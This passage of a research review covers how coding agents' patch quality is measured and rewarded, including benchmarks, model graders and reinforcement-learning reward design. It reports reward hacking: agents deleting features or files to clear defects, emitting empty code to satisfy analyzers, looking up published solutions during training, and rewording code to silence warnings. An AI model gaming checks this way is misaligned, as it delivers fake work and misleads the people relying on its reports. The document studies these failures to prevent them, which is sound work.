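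In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference patch differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers found overlooked cases. An automatic audit also found a vulnerability in one merged patch. This is a problem for TestJack and any other method that treats the merged patch as correct.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
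| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

In these results from Cognition, the gap between the top and bottom models in the table grew from about 10 points to 28. The results don't show why the weaker models' scores fell more. Those models may write worse code, or they may simply fail more of the tests on larger tasks.

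### Can a model judge the quality of a patch?

FrontierCode, like many other benchmarks, uses a model's judgement where a program can't decide. There is little direct evidence on how closely these grades match experts' grades. Lu and colleagues report errors for their grading as a whole, not how often the model agrees with a maintainer on a single criterion. In the test by Qi and colleagues, a Claude Opus model picked the merged change in 33 of 40 pairs, or 82.5%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 68% to 91%. Choosing the better of two patches is also easier than deciding whether one patch is good enough.

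Experts don't fully agree with each other either. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. When two of SWE-NFI's authors independently judged whether changes were real improvements, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86% of cases. A model that agreed with an expert that often would be about as good as a second expert, so it would be unreasonable to demand 100%.

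Kadam cites research showing that model judges tend to favour longer answers, although that research didn't concern patches. A model grader may mistake extra comments and needless checks in a patch for thoroughness, even though they give the maintainer more to read. FrontierCode partly guards against this by using a program to enforce limits on patch size. Builders of other benchmarks could test for this bias by adding harmless padding to a patch and having the model grade it again.

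The same model can also grade the same patch differently from one run to the next. SecProbe used such disagreements to choose patches for expert review. The variation matters most when a patch's average score is near the pass mark. If a grader's scores for a patch average 72, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 70, the patch will fail 42% of the time. Averaging five gradings reduces the failure rate only to 33%.

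Errors also add up across blockers. If a model wrongly rejects a good patch on 3% of criteria, independently each time, a patch with five model-graded blockers has a 14% chance of an undeserved zero, and one with seven has a 19% chance. Averaging over many tasks and runs smooths out these random errors, but it still leaves every score too low, and it doesn't remove a consistent preference for long patches. Using tests and programs to grade the blockers where possible, and having people regrade a random sample of the model's decisions, is therefore safer.

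### One score or several?

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes the tests on 80. Of those 80 patches, 20 are insecure and 10 are clearly slower than the reference patch, with 5 patches counted in both groups. So $20 + 10 - 5 = 25$ patches have at least one flaw, and the other 55 are clean. The joint rate is 55/100, or 55%, and the clean share of the passing patches is 55/80, or 69%. This is agent A in the table, which also includes two other agents with the same joint rate.

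| Out of 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Insecure | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Slower | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| Both insecure and slower | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Clean | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Clean share of passing patches | 69% | 69% | 92% |

The three agents suit different teams, even though they would tie on a leaderboard that showed only the joint rate. Agent A is a poor choice for a team that builds login pages, and agent B is a poor choice for one that processes large files. Agent C solves fewer tasks, but only one in twelve of its passing patches has a flaw, so it suits a team with little time for review.

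Separate rates aren't enough either. Agent A's 20 insecure and 10 slower patches could leave anywhere from 50 to 60 clean ones, depending on how many were both insecure and slower. An evaluation should therefore publish the pass rate, a rate for each flaw and the joint rate.

FrontierCode's single score has the same weakness as the joint rate. An agent that clears the blockers on 50% of tasks and earns 90% of the weighted points on those tasks scores 45%. An agent that clears them on 60% of tasks and earns 75% of the points also scores 45%, although more of its patches would be mergeable.

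Maintainability has no agreed pass mark, so it is better to report it on its own scale, for example as the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. If only 30 of the 100 tasks have a security test, the security rate should cover only those 30, because a patch that nobody tested for vulnerabilities shouldn't count as secure.

### How many tasks does a security ranking need?

A scorecard of 100 tasks has a wide margin of error. Agent A's joint rate of 55% has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 65%. Rare flaws need far more tasks. To tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each group needs about

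$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

tasks. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On ordinary SWE-bench issues, confirmed vulnerabilities appeared in about 0.5% of OpenHands' patches and 0.1% of the developers'. With these rates,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.004975 + 0.000999)}{0.004^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

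SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and even the full SWE-bench has only 2,294. On 500 tasks, the worse agent would be expected to write 2.5 vulnerable patches and the better one 0.5. If one agent wrote none, the other would need to write at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. Giving both agents the same tasks barely reduces the number of tasks needed, because two agents rarely write a vulnerable patch for the same issue. Repeated runs help less than new tasks, since an agent that avoids a flaw once will often avoid it again on the same issue.

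Tasks chosen for their security traps are much more efficient than ordinary issues. Telling a rate of 45% from one of 30% takes about 160 such tasks, fewer than the 186 in SusVibes. A benchmark built from them can rank agents but can't show how often they write vulnerable code in everyday work, so a large sample of ordinary issues is still useful. If checks that reliably detect vulnerabilities find none in an agent's patches for 500 ordinary issues, its true rate of vulnerable patches is probably below 0.6%.

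## Do instructions, analyzer feedback or choosing among several patches help?

The best-supported way to improve a model's code without retraining the model is to have it write several versions and keep the one a scoring rule ranks highest. With the same number of requests to the model, this works about as well as more elaborate methods or better, though most of the evidence comes from short programs. Feeding analyzer warnings back to the model reliably removes the warnings but improves other measures of quality much less.

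### Seven methods

Kadam compared ten techniques under one protocol. Three of them retrain the model. The other seven only change how it is used:

- In quality prompting, the prompt names the quality wanted, such as security.
- In planning, the model outlines the program's structure before it writes any code.
- In retrieval, the prompt includes passages from style guides and examples of secure code.
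- In self-revision, the model criticizes its own draft and then rewrites it.
- In review, the model criticizes the draft in a separate conversation, as a reviewer with a rubric.
- In an analyzer loop, static analyzers check the draft and the model receives up to three warnings per round, security first. A revision replaces the old version only if it passes the tests the model can see and has fewer warnings.
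- In best-of-n, the model writes n separate versions. A program discards those that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of warnings.

### Why eight calls should compete with eight samples

Most of these methods make several calls (requests to the model) for each task, and published studies often compare the result with a single draft. Suppose a model writes clean, working code 30% of the time, and a method that drafts, criticizes and revises in eight calls raises this to 60%. The method seems to double the success rate. But if the model simply wrote eight independent drafts, the chance that at least one was clean and working would be

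$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 94\%$$

A scoring rule that picked a good draft two-thirds of the time when there was one would then succeed on 63% of tasks, slightly more than the elaborate method. Real drafts from one model share many mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Only an experiment can show which method succeeds more often.

In Kadam's experiment, a single draft by Claude Opus 5.5 drew 21.4 maintainability warnings per thousand lines. Self-revision with four calls reduced this only to 20.5, while choosing the best of four patches reduced it to 15.3.

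Kadam allowed each method 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task. Quality prompting, planning and retrieval need only one call, so Kadam used their remaining calls to write more versions and ranked the versions as in best-of-n. The budgets are not perfectly equal, because calls vary in length and the methods that revise a draft often stopped early, using about 60% of their allowed calls on average.

### Results on four models

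The warning count favours best-of-n, because the ranking rule uses it to choose. Kadam therefore relies mainly on four measures that the rule does not use:

- a score for how hard the code is to follow,
- a rating from 1 to 5 by a model acting as judge, and
- the share of programs that both work and are secure on two benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench, which run security tests or attacks.

With four models (Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4), this gives 16 comparisons per method.

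| Method, with four calls | Better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality prompting | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Planning | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-revision | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Review | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Analyzer loop | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Kadam reports that best-of-n "matches or beats" each of the first five methods in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, counting any difference within the 95% interval as a match. Across those 80 comparisons, best-of-4 did better in 33, worse in 10 and matched in 37.

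Of the 33 wins, 15 came from the security benchmarks and another 15 from the judge, which was Opus 5.5 itself. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave similar results, but two human raters saw no clear difference. They scored the other methods' code 0.04 to 0.19 points below best-of-4's on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The raters were Kadam and a colleague, but neither knew which method had produced the code.

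Best-of-n used the analyzers to choose among patches, while self-revision and review had no access to them. That extra information may partly explain best-of-n's advantage over the other two methods, so the experiment doesn't show that generating more patches would be enough without a good way to rank them.

None of the four measures concerns speed. On two benchmarks that time programs, the methods other than best-of-4 scored higher in 43 of 48 comparisons, 17 of them beyond the interval. On a third benchmark, which counts processor instructions and is less noisy, they scored higher in only 5 of 24. There is no particular reason to expect best-of-n to produce fast code when the ranking rule doesn't measure speed.

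#### What a quality prompt does by itself

With one call, there is only one program to choose from, so only the prompt can make a difference. In this setting, prompting for quality raised maintainability warnings by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines on all four models. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so warnings per program rose by an even larger percentage. Complexity hardly changed, and the judge's rating rose by at most 0.14 points.

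Asking for good code can still help. Every prompt in the maintainability benchmarks, including the one for the single draft, already states a requirement such as a naming rule or a length limit, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second request. In SlopCodeBench, where the basic prompt didn't mention quality, adding a list of faults to avoid made programs much less eroded from the start.

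The baseline prompts in CWEval contain no security hint. Adding a security instruction lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 1.0 to 8.8 percentage points on three models, and raised it by 11.4 points on the fourth. In SusVibes, naming the exact weakness brought only a small gain.

### Fewer warnings without much better code

Compared with a single draft, the analyzer loop reduced maintainability warnings per thousand lines by 61% to 64%, and security warnings by a similar percentage. It left far fewer of both than best-of-4 did on every model.

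The independent measures don't show a comparable improvement. The judge rated the loop's code 0.20 to 0.23 points above a single draft on three models and below it on the fourth. On all four models, it rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points below best-of-4's, so the same number of calls produced higher-rated code when the model used them to write separate versions.

The security results are similar. On a set of 470 programming requests, the share of programs with a security warning fell from 43–49% to 14–16%. But on BaxBench, which attacks the finished programs, the share that worked and withstood the attacks rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and there was no clear difference from choosing the best of four attempts.

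A model can clear an analyzer's warning by rewording the line that caused it, and it gets no warning about a missing permission check or a confusing design. Kadam cites a user study of the repair tool CORE in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL. Feeding warnings back to the model is useful to a team that must meet an analyzer's rules before merging, but a falling warning count is poor evidence that the code has become safer or easier to maintain.

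### Do these methods break working code?

The analyzer loop appeared to make programs less correct on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with extra tests, but not on contest problems published after the models' training.

| Model | HumanEval+, one draft | HumanEval+, analyzer loop | New contests, one draft | New contests, analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
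| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 86.1% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 84.1% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 84.9% | 21.9% | 22.7% |

Most of the other methods also lowered the HumanEval+ scores of Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. On the new contests, no method's score differed from that of a single draft by more than the margin of error.

Because of this contrast, Kadam suspects that HumanEval+ is contaminated, meaning that the models saw its problems in training. The original HumanEval problems have been public since 2021, and a model that remembers a solution may write it correctly at first and then break it while revising. But the pattern also fits a ceiling effect. When a model already solves 96% of the problems, revision can fix at most the remaining 4% but could break any of the others. Kadam does not decide between the two explanations. Results on the new contests can't settle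 the question because no model scores near 100% on them, and their margin of error of about six points could hide a small loss.

With best-of-n, both Gemma models solved fewer HumanEval+ problems as the number of versions grew. The ranking rule doesn't use the hidden tests, so with more versions to choose from, it is more likely to select a wrong program that passes the visible tests and has very few warnings.

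### Sixty-six published techniques

Seven methods are a small sample of the literature, so Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Each was either among the most cited of its kind or had especially large reported gains. By simple averages, 51 of the 66 beat a single draft on every measure of the quality they were meant to improve.

Of 66 techniques compared with best-of-n using about four calls, one did better on its main measure by more than the 95% interval, 22 did worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. If all 66 were equal to best-of-n, chance would produce about $66 \times 0.025 \approx 1.7$ such improvements, so the one observed, from a self-revision method called CodeChain, may be due to chance.

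The techniques used between one and about eight calls, so four-call best-of-n is too hard a comparison for some and too easy for others. Kadam also compared each family of techniques with best-of-n using roughly the same number of calls. By simple averages, 19 of the 66 beat this matched version on every relevant measure, compared with 16 that beat the four-call version, so the unequal numbers of calls don't explain the poor results.

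Many techniques also improved an easy measure without improving a harder one. Of the 29 techniques meant to make code more secure, 23 resulted in fewer hits from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that both worked and were secure. All 22 techniques meant to make code faster shortened running times compared with a single draft, but only 9 improved the score based on instruction counts.

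Kadam, the paper's only author, used Claude models to screen the literature from which the 66 techniques come. A second person checked samples of the screening and agreed with the models on 91% of abstracts and 80% of full texts. Screening errors could affect which techniques Kadam tested, but not how they scored. A more important limitation is that all 66 ran on one mid-sized model. Kadam also had to rebuild many of them, and could check 52 against a published number, of which 48 came within 5%.

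### What happens with whole repositories

Kadam came closer to testing agents' patches by running the seven methods on DeepSWE's 113 repository tasks with thirteen models. Here each "call" was a complete agent run, so best-of-4 meant four full attempts at the task.

Best-of-4 passed more tasks than a single run on 8 of the 13 models and fewer on 5, with differences from −3.3 to +5.2 percentage points. The analyzer loop passed fewer than a single run on 11 models. Opus 5.5's pass rate fell from 75.2% to between 66.2% and 68.5% with planning, retrieval, self-revision or the analyzer loop. Extra runs can therefore cost several times as much as a single run and still produce fewer working patches.

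Kadam tested only whether agents' patches pass, not whether the methods make them more secure or maintainable, so the case for using best-of-n in repositories rests on results from shorter programs. Analyzer scores may also be of little use for choosing among small bug fixes. Sun and colleagues found that CodeQL and CodeScene rated most agents' patches as neutral, and candidates with the same score can't be ranked.

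#### Analyzer feedback on SWE-bench issues

The same team had already tried feedback on repository patches in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025). They took 17 SWE-bench Lite issues that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o had all solved. They gave each model its own working patch, listed the CodeQL warnings with their locations, and asked it to rewrite the patch. Separate prompts asked for better maintainability, security, running time or memory use.

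Many of the new patches no longer worked. With the security prompt, only two of GPT-4o's 17 patches still passed. Some failed because of their format. The models had to write the patch out directly, and many patches did not match the files they were supposed to change.

With the maintainability prompt, 16 of Claude's patches still passed their tests. The number of maintainability warnings fell for one, rose for two and stayed the same for 13. In one Django patch, it rose from 3 to 44. The decrease, in an xarray patch, probably wasn't caused by the feedback, because the number fell from 386 to 181 whichever quality the prompt asked for. Of the nine GPT-4o patches that still passed, five had fewer warnings and none had more.

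Running times often fell, but that may not be a real gain either. For one Django issue, the tests took 7 to 13 seconds with the three models' first patches and about 6 seconds with every new patch that passed, regardless of the model or prompt. This agreement suggests that measurement conditions changed between the two rounds. The experiment is weak evidence about current agents because it covered only 17 issues and used models from 2024 and 2025.

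### Feedback about rules the agent doesn't know

Feedback can help much more when it contains information the agent could not easily work out. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to real projects. Most broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on console output in service code. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times with a general instruction to review it, and five times with an external checker's findings, which gave each defect's location and the goal of the repair.

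| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with findings | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its new feature. Giving a model the findings roughly doubled or tripled its cost, so the same model's runs with and without them did not have equal budgets. But Sonnet with the findings repaired twice as many runs as the much stronger Fable did without them, at about a fifth of the cost, so extra spending can't explain the whole gain.

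Without help, the agents repaired nearly every defect that was visible in the code itself. They had the most trouble with architectural rules, where they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone and in 35 to 45 with the findings. This helps explain why feedback worked much better here than in Kadam's experiment, where the analyzers mostly reported general faults that a model could recognise by itself.

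Wynter's company sells the checker, but the program that scored the repairs did not use it. The comparison also favors the checker because it found all 31 planted defects and gave the agent their locations. Wynter did not test whether a plain written list of the project's rules would have helped as much.

Some agents removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. Fable did this, or removed the new feature in some other way, in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. It never did so when it had the checker's findings, because the checker also reported deleted files. When Wynter turned off those reports, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs, up from none, and Sonnet in 29, up from 2. Anyone who counts only the remaining warnings would record those removals as successful repairs.

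## How can these qualities be built into the reward used in training?

The safest published way to include quality in a reward is to count it only for patches that pass the tests. On short programs, rewards that combine tests with an analyzer have greatly increased the share of code that works and triggers no warnings. There is much less evidence for agents that work in whole repositories, and almost none for rewards based on security or speed.

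### Learning from test results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts with a high score, or reward, more likely. For coding agents, the reward is usually 1 if the patch passes every required test and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard recipe.

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the procedure compares the attempts. If $n$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

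$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If three of four patches pass, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing patch gets +0.58 and the failing one gets −1.73. The three passing patches get the same credit even if one is as insecure as the library search.

If all four pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, however much the patches differ in quality. This happens more often as models improve.

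Rewarding a patch for the share of tests it passes, instead of all or nothing, doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues point out that a feature may have one hard test or a hundred trivial ones, many of which passed before the patch. Their method gives more weight to tests that few patches pass. But it still rewards only what the tests check, so patches that pass every test get the same reward.

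Training on tests alone can also make code less secure. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models on short Python tasks. In one set of tasks, the models write database queries. Tests check the results, and an analyzer checks whether user input reaches the database without protection. Before training, the largest model (7 billion parameters) wrote code that passed the analyzer on 75 of 85 tasks and the tests on 55. After training on the tests alone, its code passed the tests on 74 tasks but the analyzer on only 5.

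Security collapsed in the same way in both smaller models, perhaps because pasting values into a query is often the easiest way to get the right rows. On another set of tasks, covering 17 types of weakness, the share of the largest model's programs that the analyzer accepted fell only from 39% to 35%. The damage therefore depends on whether an insecure shortcut helps to pass the tests.

### Adding quality to the reward

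The simplest way to include quality is a weighted sum. As an illustration, let $T$ be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, let $Q$ be a quality score from 0 to 1, and set

$$R = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,Q$$

If the reward gives passing the tests a weight of 0.4 and quality a weight of 0.6, a working patch with a quality of 0.2 scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. An empty patch fails the tests but scores 0.60, because an analyzer finds nothing wrong with it. A working patch therefore needs a quality above one third to score higher than an empty one.

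When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early experiments, their model learned to produce empty code or comments. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *PurpCode*, which describes training a model to write secure code and refuse to help attackers. Models learned that writing no code is always "secure". The researchers then gave the full reward on security tasks only for an answer that contained code and passed the analyzer, and 0.8 for a refusal.

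Liu and colleagues kept a partial reward for refusals in PurpCode's training because the model should turn down malicious requests. But refusing earns more on average than answering on any request where the model writes secure code less than 80% of the time. The training also includes ordinary coding problems and basic security questions, on which a refusal earns nothing. They report that the finished model refused harmless requests less often than before.

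A weighted sum can work if the model can earn both parts. REAL, a method from Yao and colleagues, averages a quality score of 0 or 1 with the share of tests passed, and gives −1 to a program that can't run. A harmless program that does nothing useful and a working program with a vulnerability both earn 0.5, while a working program without a vulnerability earns 1. REAL's training method is older than GRPO and doesn't compare attempts within a group.

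| Reward used to train the 7B model | 17 weakness types | Database queries | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.0% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 28.7% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Analyzer only | 28.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| Both | 61.6% | 85.9% | 62.0% |

(Figures are joint rates, the share of all tasks with a program that passes the tests and draws no warning.)

The combined reward did best on all three sets of tasks, and the share of programs that passed the tests was at most 2.4 percentage points lower than with training on tests alone. The only check of maintainability was MyPy, a tool that reports missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python. A model can pass this check by adding annotations to a badly organised program. The solutions were also short, at 128 to 203 tokens on average, so the results may not apply to patches for large projects.

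#### Quality counts only if the tests pass

A gate removes the incentive to hand in an empty patch. With the same illustrative weights, the reward becomes

$$R = T\,(0.4 + 0.6\,Q)$$

The poor but working patch still scores 0.52, and the empty patch scores 0.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a gate with two alternatives, using a method called Posterior-GRPO in an earlier version. It rewarded the quality of the model's written reasoning, not the quality of its code. A separate model scored the reasoning from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted answer earned 1 point, and so did a program that passed all its tests.

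| Reward for the reasoning | Most a failing program can earn | Least a passing program can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Always added | 2 | 2 |
| Added only if all tests pass | 1 | 2 |

(The totals assume a correctly formatted answer.)

When the researchers always added the reasoning score, it rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the model's coding performance stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and the programs improved. A third version, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than simple addition but worse than the gate. These comparisons covered the first 500 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model.

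In the full experiment, the same model averaged 50.4% across several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training without the reasoning reward, and 58.5% after training with the gated reasoning reward. This supports using the gate to add a score that is easy to game, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way would write more secure or maintainable code.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also advises using learned judgements of quality only after a program has passed its tests. But if no patch in a group passes, as can happen on hard tasks, the model gets no credit for writing one more cleanly than another.

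A gate also depends on tests that are hard to cheat. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reviewed what its agents did during training. Runs in which an agent retrieved part of the published solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training rewarded looking up the answer. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts on three SWE-bench variants fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

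### How GRPO turns small differences into large ones

With a gated quality reward, patches that all pass can still have different advantages. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which causes another problem. Suppose four passing patches have quality scores of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, and quality has a weight of only 0.1. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this part.) The rewards are 1.048, 1.050, 1.050 and 1.052. Their mean is 1.050 and their standard deviation is about 0.0014, so the advantages are

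$$\frac{-0.002}{0.0014} \approx -1.4, \qquad 0, \qquad 0, \qquad \frac{+0.002}{0.0014} \approx +1.4$$

Four patches with scores of 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 would get exactly the same advantages, although the best and worst of them differ 20 times as much. A smaller weight wouldn't help. For a weight $w$ and passing patches only,

$$A_i = \frac{w\,(Q_i - \bar{Q})}{w\,\text{std}(Q)} = \frac{Q_i - \bar{Q}}{\text{std}(Q)}$$

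and $w$ cancels out. If the grader's scores vary by 0.02 from one reading to the next, the model gets a strong push in a direction that is close to random.

The weight does matter when some patches fail. If three patches with scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 pass and a fourth fails, the passing ones get advantages of 0.573, 0.577 and 0.582, and the failing one gets −1.73. The grader's noise is then harmless, but a real difference in quality would also have little effect. With the same reward, quality can therefore have almost no effect on the advantages for hard tasks, where some patches fail, but determine them entirely for easy tasks, where all patches pass.

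Random grading errors slow training down but partly cancel out over thousands of tasks, whereas a consistent bias does not. If a grader gives slightly higher scores to longer patches, every group in which all patches pass will push the model towards longer patches at full strength.

Developers have several ways to limit the problem:

- They can round the scores or ignore differences below a threshold. If the grader rounds to the nearest quarter, all four patches in the first example score 0.5 and tie. A patch near a rounding boundary can still land on either side.
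- They can omit the division. The advantages in the first example are then −0.002, 0, 0 and +0.002, and those in the second are −0.04, 0, 0 and +0.04. The weight matters again, so it must be large enough for quality to have some effect.
- They can grade each patch several times and average the scores. Five gradings reduce random noise from 0.02 to about 0.009. But if the patches are equally good, GRPO's division will enlarge whatever noise remains, so this works best together with one of the other two.

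A reward for speed would need such protection most. On ordinary SWE-bench issues, the median spread in instruction counts between correct patches was only 0.21%, and GRPO would give that the same weight as an eightfold difference. It would be safer to penalize only patches that use, say, 50% more instructions than the group's median. The timed inputs would also have to vary, so that the agent can't earn a higher reward by storing results.

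Security flaws are rare in patches for ordinary issues. If each patch has a 0.5% chance of a vulnerability, about 92% of groups of 16 patches contain none, and a security reward gives every patch in those groups the same score. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined rewards for working code and for security on programming-contest tasks, but its analyzer found no weaknesses in the small evaluation. Training for security therefore needs tasks on which the model often makes security mistakes.

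### Where the quality score could come from

An analyzer gives the same score to the same code every time, and it can be fast enough for training. PurpCode's developers found that starting the analyzer separately for each answer was far too slow, so they put many answers into one request and could check thousands in under a minute. But analyzers cover only some types of weakness. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyzer with a model trained to detect vulnerabilities, partly because analyzers are hard to apply to single functions.

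Another option is a reward model, which learns from pairs of examples which one people prefer. For Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, the examples were mostly changes that developers had made to public projects, each with one clear purpose such as saving memory or closing a security hole. The version after the change counts as the better one. If the model gives the better version a score of $r_c$ and the other $r_r$, training raises

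$$P(\text{better version wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Paul and colleagues trained models of six sizes on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, using a prompt to tell the model which of five criteria to apply. They tested these and existing reward models on about 8,900 other pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Maintainability | Security |
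|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B, best earlier model on average | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis 8B, trained on correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis 8B, trained on all five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis 32B, trained on all five | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

The second row shows that a model can become good at recognising correct code while remaining poor at judging speed or maintainability. Adding the other criteria didn't make it worse at judging correctness.

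These figures probably overstate how well Themis would work as a training reward. Many of the test pairs came from the same kind of source as the training pairs, though from different projects. Each of those pairs also contains a deliberate improvement, whereas patches from one agent for one issue may differ only slightly.

Training will also push a model toward code that the grader overrates. In a test with programs altered to fool a judge, the largest Themis model rated the correct program higher 81% to 83% of the time. That is much better than Athene's 52% to 54%, but it still leaves many errors that a model could exploit. The test covered only correctness, so it doesn't show how easily a model could inflate the other four scores. Paul and colleagues did not train a coding model with Themis, and Kadam found no well-documented case of reinforcement learning with a reward model of this kind.

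### Agents that work in whole repositories

In 2026 a few teams began to add judgements of quality to the training of repository agents. The most direct example comes from Xiaomi, in Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. Their method, GAGAR, has the agent attempt each task 16 times and keeps only the groups in which some patches pass and others fail. A second agent then compares all the attempts. It can read the repository and run checks, and it ranks the passing patches by five criteria:

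- whether the approach suits the problem,
- how precisely the patch implements it,
- whether it avoids unnecessary changes,
- whether it avoids side effects, and
- whether it follows the project's conventions.

The grader may declare ties, and it has to support any criticism with evidence from the patch, the run or a test. Each passing patch $i$ gets a factor $f_i$ of at most 1, with lower values for worse patches. If $\bar{R}$ is the share of attempts that passed and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor among them, a passing patch's advantage is

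$$A_i = (1 - \bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

Suppose three of four patches pass, with factors (also invented) of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Each passing patch would get 0.25 without the grading, but with it they get 0.3125, 0.25 and 0.1875. The failing patch still gets −0.75. Dividing by $\bar{f}$ keeps the total credit for passing patches the same. When Dong and colleagues merely reduced the credit for poor patches, the agent's runs quickly grew longer and its results became unstable.

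GAGAR avoids the noise problem by using ties, omitting the division by the standard deviation, and dropping the groups in which every patch passes. But tests alone give no training signal in those groups, so dropping them means the agent never learns to write better patches for tasks it always solves. Even the worst passing patch in the remaining groups gets a positive advantage, so training still raises its probability, though by less than that of a better patch.

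Compared with training the same model on tests alone, GAGAR led to higher pass rates on DeepSWE later in training and shorter runs on both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. The team compared the quality of passing patches using a blinded evaluation with a rubric. This is the same kind of measure as the reward, so it is weaker evidence of quality than attacks, timings or later changes to the code would be. Grading is also slow. Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds per group, and a grader Xiaomi trained for the purpose took about 600.

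In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ByteDance used a rubric to choose training examples instead of as a reward. An agent proposed several next steps at a time, and a grader that could see the reference patch picked one. The team kept a run for training only if the final patch passed the tests. Training on 500 such runs raised the agent's resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified from 28.0% to as much as 42.6%, compared with 36.6% when the team selected runs by tests alone.

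The rubric covered how the agent worked, such as whether it ran tests and avoided repeated errors, so that gain isn't evidence of better code. The best version also used more computation than the comparison method, because it generated five candidates at every step. Huang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with these grades to future work.

*CodeMidas* (2026) and the survey by Masud and colleagues describe other rewards for repository agents, which mostly concern correctness or progress on the task. One of them, SWE-RL, rewards similarity to the developers' reference patch. This might pass on some of the developers' good habits, but it penalizes equally good solutions that look different and rewards any weakness in the reference patch.

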